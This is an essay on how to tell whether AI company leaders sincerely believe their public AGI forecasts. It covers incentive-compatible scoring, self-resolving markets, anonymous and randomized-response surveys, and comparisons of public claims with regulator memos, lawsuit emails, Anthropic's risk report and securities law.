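The method has a particular weakness when used to learn what AI companies know. Forecasters with private information score better by leaving it out, since the other team probably doesn't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. That makes sense for an obscure article in a foreign language, but each person's chance of finding an unpublished result inside a laboratory might be 0.1 per cent, in which case the other team will miss it about 95 per cent of the time.

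### Self-resolving markets

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that settles on its own last forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a new probability. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. A 2 per cent chance, for example, gives it an average length of 50 forecasts. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether she moved the forecast towards the final one:

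*r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)]

where *q*₀ is the forecast she found, *q* is the one she left and *r* is the final one. If she raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 30 to 40 per cent and the market closes at 50, she earns 0.07 points. If it closes at 20, she loses about as much.

The last forecast stands in for the truth because the person making it has seen every earlier forecast. The flat fee keeps a gap between her and the people whose pay depends on her forecast. Without that gap, someone near the end could push the market towards an extreme and hope that the last forecaster believed the move. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough fresh evidence in the gap, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. Collusion is also less tempting than in peer prediction, because forecasters who all repeat 30 per cent don't move the forecast and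 so earn nothing.

The proof requires each person's evidence to be independent of the others', given the true answer. Ten AI researchers who have all read the same company announcement don't meet that condition. The proof also requires everyone to start from the same expectations. If a forecaster privately gives AGI a 10 per cent chance, but finds the market at 30 per cent and is sure that enthusiasts will push it up to 50 per cent, she expects to lose 0.42 points by reporting 10 per cent and to gain 0.09 by reporting 50 per cent.

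Srinivasan and colleagues call experimental tests the most important next step. Forsell and colleagues did settle a real market this way, though they hadn't planned to. Psychologists traded on whether studies in their field would replicate, and when the replications took too long, the market paid out on the final prices. According to Lehmann, none of the psychologists objected. But they had traded expecting the market to settle on real results, so their forecasts are little evidence of how people behave when they know it won't.

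### The payment or the promise

In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and argues, as Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) did, that it works because participants trust what they are told, so it would work just as well if the organiser never calculated a score.

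The promise seems to make people more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Participants who earned a little for every name they claimed to know claimed more of the invented ones, but this effect almost vanished among those who had been told that honesty would pay. In another experiment, people asked hypothetically said they would give 77 per cent of their earnings to charity, while those deciding with real money gave 44 per cent. People asked hypothetically after hearing the promise said 47 per cent.

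Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when they asked students to vote on a donation. The share in favour was 40 per cent when the money was real, 81 per cent when it was hypothetical, and 66 per cent when it was hypothetical with the promise added. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no difference on ordinary questions about health, well-being and language skills, perhaps because people had little reason to lie about them.

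The same doubt applies to a well-known field use of the serum, a 2012 survey in which John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. If people admit more after reading that honesty is rewarded, the cause may be that sentence rather than the scoring formula. To separate the two, an organiser could make every group the same promise but calculate real scores for only one, and show people their scores as they go along. Weaver and Prelec partly did this in one experiment, where they made no promise and only showed participants their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

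The clearest evidence that payment itself has an effect comes from peer betting, a related method where people bet on how others will answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained the rewards in full and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to get a clue. Those whose pay depended on their peers' answers did more of this work than those on a flat fee, but less than those paid for being right. In a second study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infection-control guidance by 10 per cent. But participants also said they understood the survey less well, and a very similar method had no effect in another experiment. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend any of these methods yet for science, policy or business.

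Long-range forecasting has hardly been tested fairly. Mandal and colleagues tried to study it in 2020, but Lehmann points out that their participants' average error was larger than random guessing would have produced, so they had no foresight that payment could reveal.

### Company leaders as respondents

These methods suit the heads of AI companies poorly. There are only a few of them, and in the example with five respondents the truth serum rewarded a lie. They could also coordinate without conspiring, because each has read the others' interviews and the dates given there are obvious ones to choose. A leader who privately expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will say 2029 earns the most under reciprocal scoring by saying 2029. If the others sincerely believe 2029 because people who expect AGI early tend to run AI companies, the method rewards her for adopting their mistake.

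The payments would also have to outweigh what a leader gains from giving an early date. In the truth-serum example, a doubter who says yes gives up only about 0.33 points, even in a large group. If saying yes were worth $10 million to her, each point would have to be worth more than $30 million to keep her honest. If she then told the truth and 60 per cent of the group were believers, she would lose about $15 million. The client could remove most of her outside gain by keeping her answer secret, but then her honesty would depend more on the secrecy than on the truth serum.

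A simple promise that honest answers will be rewarded would probably be less effective with executives than with students. Executives can hire someone to read the formula, and they have good reason to wonder who will see their answers. Barrage and Lee found that the promise affected only women and inexperienced respondents, and Lehmann suggests it may have little effect on a panel of experienced men. That was one small finding among students, but most of the executives whose AGI dates make the news are experienced men.

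The methods look more useful for a large panel of outside researchers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions that nobody can score objectively. Such a panel could supply the independent forecast that a listener needs to correct a leader's date. Its members have less to gain from forecasting an early date, so payment would mainly need to get them to do the research, and reciprocal scoring and peer betting have the best experimental support for that purpose. The panel wouldn't reveal what the laboratories know, and if the whole field is too optimistic, the panel will be too.

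## Anonymous surveys and indirect questions

People who work at AI companies know things that an outside panel doesn't, but few of them want to be quoted contradicting their chief executive. An anonymous survey is the easiest way to ask them. If nobody knows which forecast an engineer made, nobody can admire her for a bold one or blame her for a gloomy one.

Anonymity doesn't reduce sincere optimism or stop people from trying to influence the published result. Suppose 60 employees with shares in the same company answer a survey, and all would gain if investors saw an early average date. One employee who says 2030 instead of 2050 moves the average by only four months, but if half do it, the average moves by ten years. Publishing the median instead makes wild exaggeration pointless, because an answer earlier than the median has the same effect whether it is one year earlier or twenty. But employees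 who expect a late date can still pull the median forward by naming an early one.

An organiser can also hide names from readers while knowing who said what. That is enough protection for an employee who worries about journalists, but not if her employer is running the survey.

### Named and anonymous economists

Two surveys of American economists come closest to a natural experiment. One, in *Business Week*, printed its forecasters' names. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that these economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established. His sample covered 118 economists between 1971 and 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). With every ten years of experience, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, when growth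 itself was often only 2 or 3 per cent.

The 11 economists who founded consulting firms named after themselves began making much more radical forecasts, while those who stayed with one employer changed little, so age probably wasn't the cause. Lamont thinks owners want publicity more than employees do, and that good predictions help a forecaster's reputation more than bad ones hurt it.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, publishes forecasts without naming the forecasters. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on this survey and contradicted his results. Stark thought a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both sets of results. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because an economist gets no publicity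 from a forecast nobody can trace to her.

The comparison is suggestive, but economists weren't randomly assigned to the named or anonymous survey. Experience is also hard to measure in the anonymous survey. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, explain that each respondent has an identification number, which sometimes stays with the firm when an economist leaves. So a long record may belong to several people.

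The anonymous answers may not be fully honest either. Gemmi and Valchev found that professional forecasters' incentives to stand out distort their survey answers, and that the distortion is absent from forecasts made without those incentives. *Biased surveys*, a set of slides on the same research, uses data from the anonymous Philadelphia survey to estimate that forecasters' honest beliefs differ from one another by 30 to 100 per cent less than their published forecasts do. One possible reason is that many of these economists also take part in surveys that print their names, and may send Philadelphia the same striking number they prepared for the newspapers.

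Forecasters who want attention also distort their forecasts differently from those who want investors' money. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied 20 years of growth forecasts from a newsletter that named its contributors. Independent consultants, who depend on publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Economists at industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37. But the type of employer made almost no difference to whether forecasts were too high or too low.

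Their model is a contest for attention much like Ottaviani and Sørensen's. In its simplest form, where only publicity matters, forecasters spread their predictions across the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely each is. If 100 forecasters all give a technology a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2030, a 50 per cent chance of 2035 and a 30 per cent chance of 2045, then 20 of them will name 2030, 50 will name 2035 and 30 will name 2045. They appear to disagree, though they all believe the same thing, and their average is the same as if they had all answered honestly. Hiding their names would reduce the apparent disagreement without changing the average.

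The forecasters in Ito's 1990 study of exchange rates, which Laster and colleagues describe, are a closer parallel to company leaders. Ito found that they leaned towards whatever outcome would benefit their employers, but he couldn't tell whether they did so deliberately or through wishful thinking. Anonymity could only help if the bias was deliberate.

### Hiding an individual's answer

Some survey methods protect respondents' privacy even from the organiser. The economist Stanley Warner introduced one, randomized response, in 1965. Each respondent privately uses a device such as a spinner to choose between two statements: "I expect AGI by the end of 2030" and "I don't expect AGI by the end of 2030". She then says whether the chosen statement is true for her, without revealing which one it was.

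Let *p* be the chance that the spinner chooses the first statement, and *π* the share of the group who expect AGI by then. The share who answer "true", *λ*, should be

*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*), which gives *π* = (*λ* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 75 per cent and 60 out of 100 people say "true", the organiser estimates that 70 of the 100 expect AGI by the end of 2030.

The extra randomness makes the estimate less precise. With *n* respondents, its standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

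√[*λ*(1 − *λ*) / *n*] / (2*p* − 1)

For 100 people and a true share of 50 per cent, the standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if the same people were asked directly. The organiser would need to put the indirect question to 400 people to match the precision of asking 100 directly.

The protection is also incomplete. If half the staff expect AGI by 2030, a manager who learned that an employee had said "true" could infer a 75 per cent chance that she expects it too. Lowering *p* to 60 per cent would reduce that chance to 60 per cent, but it would raise the standard error for 100 people to 25 percentage points, making the estimate too imprecise to be much use.

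A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. The organiser randomly divides respondents into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true for her. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus the sensitive one, such as "I think our company's public timeline is too early". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40 per cent of the staff think the timeline is too early. Nobody has to say which statements are true for her, although a respondent who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive one is.

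This method is even less precise. If individual totals typically vary by about one statement, splitting 100 people into two groups of 50 gives a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

The crosswise method doesn't need a spinner. The respondent reads a sensitive statement and a harmless one whose frequency the organiser already knows, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March", which is true for about a quarter of people. She says only whether her answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. The advantage is that neither reply looks like a confession. The calculation and the loss of precision are essentially the same as in Warner's method. If 40 per cent say "the same", about 70 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

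### Checking the methods against known answers

In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) tested survey methods against an actual election result. They asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment, which voters had rejected by about 58 to 42 per cent. This is a better test than assuming, as researchers often do, that a method works better if more people admit to something embarrassing.

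When the researchers asked directly, the share of people who said they had voted against the amendment was lower than in the official result. A list experiment came much closer. Randomized response and an endorsement experiment were among the most accurate methods. An endorsement experiment compares how people rate something with and without being told who supports it.

It is easier to ask people how they voted than when they expect AGI, because they usually remember how they voted. An engineer may have no settled view on when AGI will arrive, and then even a survey with perfect secrecy can't reveal one.

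These methods can also produce false positives. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) used the crosswise method to ask about things that hardly anyone in the sample could have experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. The estimates should have been close to zero, but they were as high as about 8 per cent. List experiments have a similar problem. Ahlquist, Mayer and Jackman used them to estimate how many Americans had voted under someone else's name, and got about the same figure as for how many had been abducted by aliens.

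Careless answers alone can cause this. If 10 per cent of respondents answer a crosswise question at random and nobody agrees with the sensitive statement, the formula will still give an estimate of 5 per cent. If 5 per cent really agree, the estimate will be 9.5 per cent. A company with very few private doubters could therefore appear to have nearly twice as many as it does. The error is smaller when opinion is evenly divided, because random answers also split evenly.

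### What AI researchers say without their names

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask directly and publish the results without names. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their combined forecast, which gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey the year before had put that date at 2060.

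About 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, a total of 2,778 people. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if those who reply resemble those who don't, but people who expect AGI soon may find the survey more interesting. If 30 per cent of researchers expected it soon and were twice as likely as the others to reply, they would make up 46 per cent of the respondents.

Wording had an even larger effect. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. Forecasts were also later when the survey named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. Changes in wording like these can obscure an executive's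 private belief about as much as her lawyers could.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies expert judgment, has a regular panel of several hundred people, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. In its first reports the institute found no systematic difference between these groups, though the panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies did. So working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough to make someone expect AGI soon. The leaders may be unusually optimistic even for their industry, or they may be giving the public earlier dates than they believe. They may also know something the panel's industry members don't, since not all of those members are from the companies closest to AGI.

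One of the panel's questions confused even some of the panellists. The institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose the fastest one as the best match for what had happened. It initially reported the average expert's answer, 23 per cent, as the chance that expert gave the scenario. But an expert who was sure that 23 per cent of the panel would choose it should have given the same answer as one who thought there was a 23 per cent chance that everyone would. One panellist later admitted to having misdescribed the question too.

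The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought was about 80 per cent likely. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only around 40 per cent, so the date by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not must be later. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

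These experts have less reason than company leaders to name early dates, but some of their forecasts have been much too late. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert expected an AI system to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so the slippage ratios were about 0.4 and 0.2. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Correcting a chief executive's date by averaging it with this panel's might therefore replace one bias with another.

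### Small polls of people close to the work

In April 2023 Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety, polled its staff. Eighteen people answered the question about AGI, and most gave either 2030 or 2035. They used Metaculus's definition and could compare their answers with its crowd forecast, then 2031, which may have pulled their answers towards that year. The year by which they thought AGI was 75 per cent likely ranged from 2029 to 2300, with a median of 2039.

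Conjecture's founder was known for expecting AGI soon, and people tend to join companies whose outlook they share, so the poll would probably have looked much the same whether AGI was near or far. It does show that short timelines at Conjecture weren't just something the founder told the public.

A survey at a summit on existential risk in February 2026 had a similar limitation. The summit drew people who were already worried about AI, and people who expect AI to arrive late have less reason to work on preventing a catastrophe. Fifty-nine of those attending, mostly leaders of organisations concerned about AI, agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates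 if the question had been only about computer work, and one put the difference at one to three years.

### Founders and investors in private

The best-known comparison between what AI insiders say on stage and in private comes from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a conference for founders and investors held in San Francisco in November 2025. Speakers were enthusiastic about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and leading investors recommended embracing the AI bubble. But Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) write in *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* that "in private some were more cautious". The hosts had surveyed the audience anonymously before the event, and respondents expected OpenAI's revenue to rise by only $10 billion in 2026, from a projected $20 billion. The organisers' later post, Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*, called the audience "a bit more restrained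 when given anonymity".

Heath's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* specifies that the question was about OpenAI's *annualized* revenue at the end of 2026, meaning its rate of sales at that time projected over a full year. The median answer was $30 billion. More than 300 people took part, mostly founders of AI companies, followed by investors, other people in the industry and journalists.

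The insiders were too cautious in forecasting that OpenAI's revenue would grow by 50 per cent in a year. The Information's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* put the company halfway to that increase by March 2026. In August, The Business Times reported a figure of over $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Revenue had doubled in about eight months and was already a third higher than the insiders had expected for December. At the end of September, Axios put it close to $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, but that figure is uncertain because Axios relied on unnamed sources.

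The survey isn't good evidence that the speakers were hiding their real views, either. Nobody matched the answers to the people on stage. If 20 speakers expected $40 billion and 280 other people expected $30 billion, the public and anonymous forecasts would differ even if everyone answered sincerely. The speakers were also mostly discussing agents, and someone can be excited about agents while doubting that OpenAI will earn the money from them. Some respondents competed with OpenAI for customers or investment. Respondents ranked OpenAI second both among the private companies they would most like to invest in and among the start-ups they would most like to bet against.

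Investors also voiced some of their private caution in public. On stage in San Francisco, the investor Ilya Fushman said of a rising technology cycle that "it's always a bubble". At the conference's London edition in 2026, 51 per cent of 57 anonymous respondents thought AI was in a bubble that wouldn't burst that year, and 5 per cent thought it was about to burst, according to Newcomer's *CVAI London*. An investor who thinks the bubble won't burst that year can sensibly keep buying while openly calling it a bubble.

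The San Francisco survey also asked when an independent committee of experts would declare that AGI had arrived, as an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft requires. The most common answer was 2030. Heath takes this as a sign of little faith in rapid progress, though he adds that the complicated arrangement may have affected the answers. A committee could take months to agree that a system qualifies. 2030 is late by the standards of Altman, Musk and Amodei, but it is far earlier than the dates most researchers give.

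| Survey | Who answered | Event | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | AI outperforms top professionals at all mainly non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Conjecture, 2023 | 18 staff | AGI as Metaculus defined it | Mostly 2030 or 2035 |
| Existential-risk summit, 2026 | 59 attendees | AI can do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
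| Cerebral Valley, 2025 | Over 300 founders, investors and others | Expert committee declares AGI | 2030 |

All five surveys hid respondents' names from readers, yet their typical answers differ by up to 20 years. Who answered and what they were asked evidently affected the results much more than anonymity did.

The surveys probably protected respondents less from the organisers. The Forecasting Research Institute follows the same panellists across rounds, so it must be able to link their answers, as the Philadelphia survey does with identification numbers. AI Impacts invited researchers individually. The Cerebral Valley hosts surveyed their own guests, who had to trust the hosts unless the form collected no identifying information. At a company as small as Conjecture, a colleague who saw the raw answers could probably guess who had written some of them.

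### A survey for laboratory staff

None of these surveys asks the employees of the leading AI companies, as a group, whether they believe their leaders' forecast dates. An outside host, such as a university survey centre, could run one that does. The host would create single-use codes, and each company would hand them out at random in sealed envelopes. The codes would stop people answering twice, but neither the host nor the company would know who had which code. Staff would answer on their own devices, and the company would never see individual replies.

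Respondents should choose from broad periods, such as before 2028, 2028 to 2030, 2031 to 2035, 2036 to 2045, and later or never. Broad periods lose some detail, but an exact year could identify an employee whose colleagues have heard her say "2041". The host should avoid publishing written comments for the same reason.

Even with broad categories, publishing too many tables can reveal a person's answer. Suppose one table shows that 30 of 50 researchers expect AGI by 2030, and another shows that 30 of the 49 who have worked there for more than a year do. Anyone who knows who the one newcomer is can work out that she doesn't. The host can prevent this by combining results from several companies, reporting only groups of at least 20 or so, and checking that nobody can isolate a person by subtracting one table from another.

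The question should describe an event instead of using the word "AGI". It could ask when an AI system will complete, without human help, at least half of the research tasks that take a skilled employee a week. Respondents should also forecast something that will be settled within a year, so that the host can later check whether the staff are any good at this. Working with a technology every day doesn't guarantee an accurate view of it. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their work when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. (Those tools are now well out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment may not be.)

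To measure promotion more directly, the host could randomly assign half the staff to say what they believe and the other half to say what they would tell a journalist who would quote them by name. The difference between the two groups would estimate how far employees' public forecasts differ from their private beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right. With 400 people, the standard error on that difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the survey could reliably detect a gap of around 14 points but would often miss a smaller one. Because the journalist question is hypothetical, the second group's answers may be more candid or more cautious than what they would actually tell a journalist.

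Most of these questions can be asked directly. Randomized response or the crosswise method would double the standard error, and employees might distrust a survey whose questions involve their mothers' birthdays. The crosswise method may be worth using for one very sensitive statement, such as "I have told people outside the company an earlier date than I believe". The host should then add a statement that is true of nobody, to measure how many false confessions the method produces.

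Employees who own shares would still have an incentive to make the published results look exciting. The host could weaken this incentive by announcing beforehand that it will publish the results only after any planned share sale. It could also ask about shareholdings in broad bands to see whether people with larger holdings give earlier dates. Payments based on other people's answers, like those of the Bayesian truth serum, are unlikely to outweigh the incentive created by a large shareholding.

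A survey like this can't reveal what the leaders themselves believe. With four chief executives, randomized response would have a standard error of 50 percentage points, and asking them directly would give them little anonymity, since any reader could guess who gave an unusual answer. If most of a company's engineers privately expected AGI ten years later than their chief executive had announced, investors would have good reason to doubt the date. But she could still sincerely believe it, and think her engineers were too focused on bugs to forecast well.

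## Private records, legal filings and conduct

Chief executives talk to regulators, write emails, sign legal filings and decide what to do with their own shares, all of which may offer evidence of an individual's beliefs that a survey can't. A listener can compare a leader's public forecast with what she or her company says or does at the same time for a different audience, much as Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared analysts' recommendations with the same analysts' earnings forecasts. The comparison works best when one person describes the same event to both audiences in the same month and one audience would punish exaggeration, but few real cases meet all these conditions.

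### What Tesla told its regulator

In January 2021, Musk told investors on Tesla's earnings call that he was highly confident the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. On 9 March, officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates self-driving cars in the state, held a call with Tesla staff, including CJ Moore, who ran the company's Autopilot software. According to an official's memo of the call, Moore said a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality". PlainSite, a website that publishes legal records, obtained the memo through a public-records request and released it that May.

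Tesla's software was then at Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means a driver has to supervise it constantly. The Tesla staff said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement when he talked about Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere by itself. They couldn't say whether that rate would get them to Level 5 by the end of the year. They said the car would have to go one or two million miles between driver interventions to move to a higher level.

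A sincere extrapolation can still require very rapid improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that the car needed help every 100 miles in March 2021. Reaching a million miles between interventions would take a ten-thousandfold improvement, or about 13 doublings. To get there by December, the distance would have to double about every three weeks.

A Tesla lawyer had been blunter in late 2020, writing to the DMV that even the final release of the company's city-driving feature would remain at Level 2. The letter is better evidence than the memo in one respect, because it is in Tesla's own words, while the memo is an official's paraphrase. But the letter described only one feature, and Musk could have had a later product in mind.

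Tesla also had a reason to understate its software's abilities to the California DMV. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's roads need a permit and have to report how often their drivers take over, and Tesla could avoid both requirements by describing its software as driver assistance. The gap between the two accounts may therefore come partly from understatement to the DMV and partly from exaggeration to investors. Moore and Musk may also have honestly disagreed.

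The memo was most useful as a warning about the date, because it gave readers in May 2021 good reason to doubt that Tesla would finish that year, whatever Musk believed.

### Emails and staff meetings

Lawsuits make franker documents public. The exhibits in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI include a July 2017 email to him from Ilya Sutskever, his fellow co-founder. Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should have proved a long-standing open theorem, and AIs should be winning programming contests consistently. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough computing power to have a chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years.

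That puts AGI as early as 2023 to 2025. Sutskever's three-year forecasts were also too early. An OpenAI system solved every problem at the world finals of a leading university programming contest in September 2025, so his programming forecast has a slippage ratio of about 2.7 on a generous reading. If he meant what he wrote, he was sincerely optimistic, and a promise of secrecy would not have changed his forecasts. But the email to Musk may also have been a sales pitch, since it argued for much more spending on hardware and Musk was OpenAI's most important donor at the time.

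In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders in an email that he gave the company a zero per cent chance of being relevant next to Google's DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He had left OpenAI's board by then and was developing AI at Tesla. OpenAI later raised far more money, so its success doesn't refute his forecast. Lawyers choose exhibits that help their side, and a line that looks revealing in court may be one of hundreds the person wrote in different moods.

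More recent evidence comes from staff meetings. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly told employees in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. In January 2025 he had said publicly that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. His remark to staff suggests that he had sincerely believed something like this and then changed his mind. It isn't conclusive, because "slower than I expected" is also a gentler explanation for a disappointing product than "I oversold it", and he would have known that his remarks could leak to the press.

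### A private report and its public version

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

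*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Readers of the public version therefore got the central estimate without the doubt around it. METR, which had access to both versions, used figures in the private one to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also concluded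 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

So the public statement was more cautious than the private one, the opposite of what critics of AI hype would expect from a company about to sell shares. Crossing the threshold brings burdensome obligations, which may have outweighed the appeal of a more exciting number. The staff who wrote the summary may also have just rounded. But the comparison is about the speed of research in August and doesn't show when anyone at Anthropic expected AGI.

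Companies can also make mistakes when they summarise their own evidence. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR recommended a larger sample, which would make any one answer matter less.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development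 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but deciding what to redact also lets Anthropic limit how well anyone can test its public claims.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, asks in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* why the findings surprised people, since laboratory staff had been saying loudly in public that their inside information pointed to short timelines. He has a point about Anthropic, because an outside group spent 11 weeks with the company's data and didn't find that its private view was less alarming than its public one. The data covered research speed over about a year, so they give much weaker support to what the same people say about 2028.

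### What securities law changes

In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor that protects listed companies' forward-looking statements from shareholders' lawsuits. A company can rely on it by labelling a forecast as a forecast and adding meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even if its warnings are inadequate, shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

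A company with good warnings can therefore win without a court ever deciding what its chief executive believed. In *Wochos v. Tesla*, shareholders sued over Tesla's goal of building 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017. They alleged that employees had told Musk it was impossible. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in January 2021, treating the goal, and statements that Tesla was on track to meet it, as protected forecasts. (Tesla reached that rate in mid-2018, so the June 2018 date that Musk met was a revised one.)

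Shareholders also sued unsuccessfully over self-driving. In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed their suit, which claimed that Musk and Tesla had exaggerated what the technology could do. She found that some of the statements were protected forecasts, and that the shareholders hadn't adequately shown that others were false or that Musk knew they were. Musk had said in 2019 that he was certain about his date for "feature complete" software. In 2022, in a separate suit by car buyers, Tesla's lawyers argued that failing to achieve a "long-term, aspirational goal" is not fraud. The lawyers' description may be closer to what the company believed, but their job was to win the case.

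Congress left initial public offerings (IPOs) out of the safe harbor. People who buy shares in an IPO can also sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision limited this liability for opinions. A sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but the company may be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion made it misleading.

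The court distinguished private belief from outcome, which matters for AGI dates. Suppose a company writes in its prospectus that it believes AGI will arrive in 2028, while its own research team expects 2033. Even if the chief executive sincerely believes in 2028, buyers could argue that she should have mentioned the team's view, so the safest course is to leave the date out.

SPACs used to offer a way around this, because many companies and their lawyers assumed that the safe harbor covered a merger with a listed shell but not an IPO. In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that removed the protection. The rules also require a SPAC to explain the assumptions behind its projections, and they make the private company legally responsible for the registration statement. If weak liability caused the inflated SPAC forecasts of 2020 and 2021, later projections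 should be rarer or more modest. But far fewer companies use SPACs now, and they may differ from those that did during the boom.

The law also affects what a company announces while it prepares an offering. When Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had submitted a draft registration statement, it added almost no detail and noted that it was publishing under Rule 135, which permits such brief notices. A chief executive who stops naming dates in her forecasts in the months before an IPO may only be following her lawyers' advice.

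### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Anthropic and the others who sign the statement are responsible for its contents, which makes it a useful comparison with what Amodei told the public that autumn.

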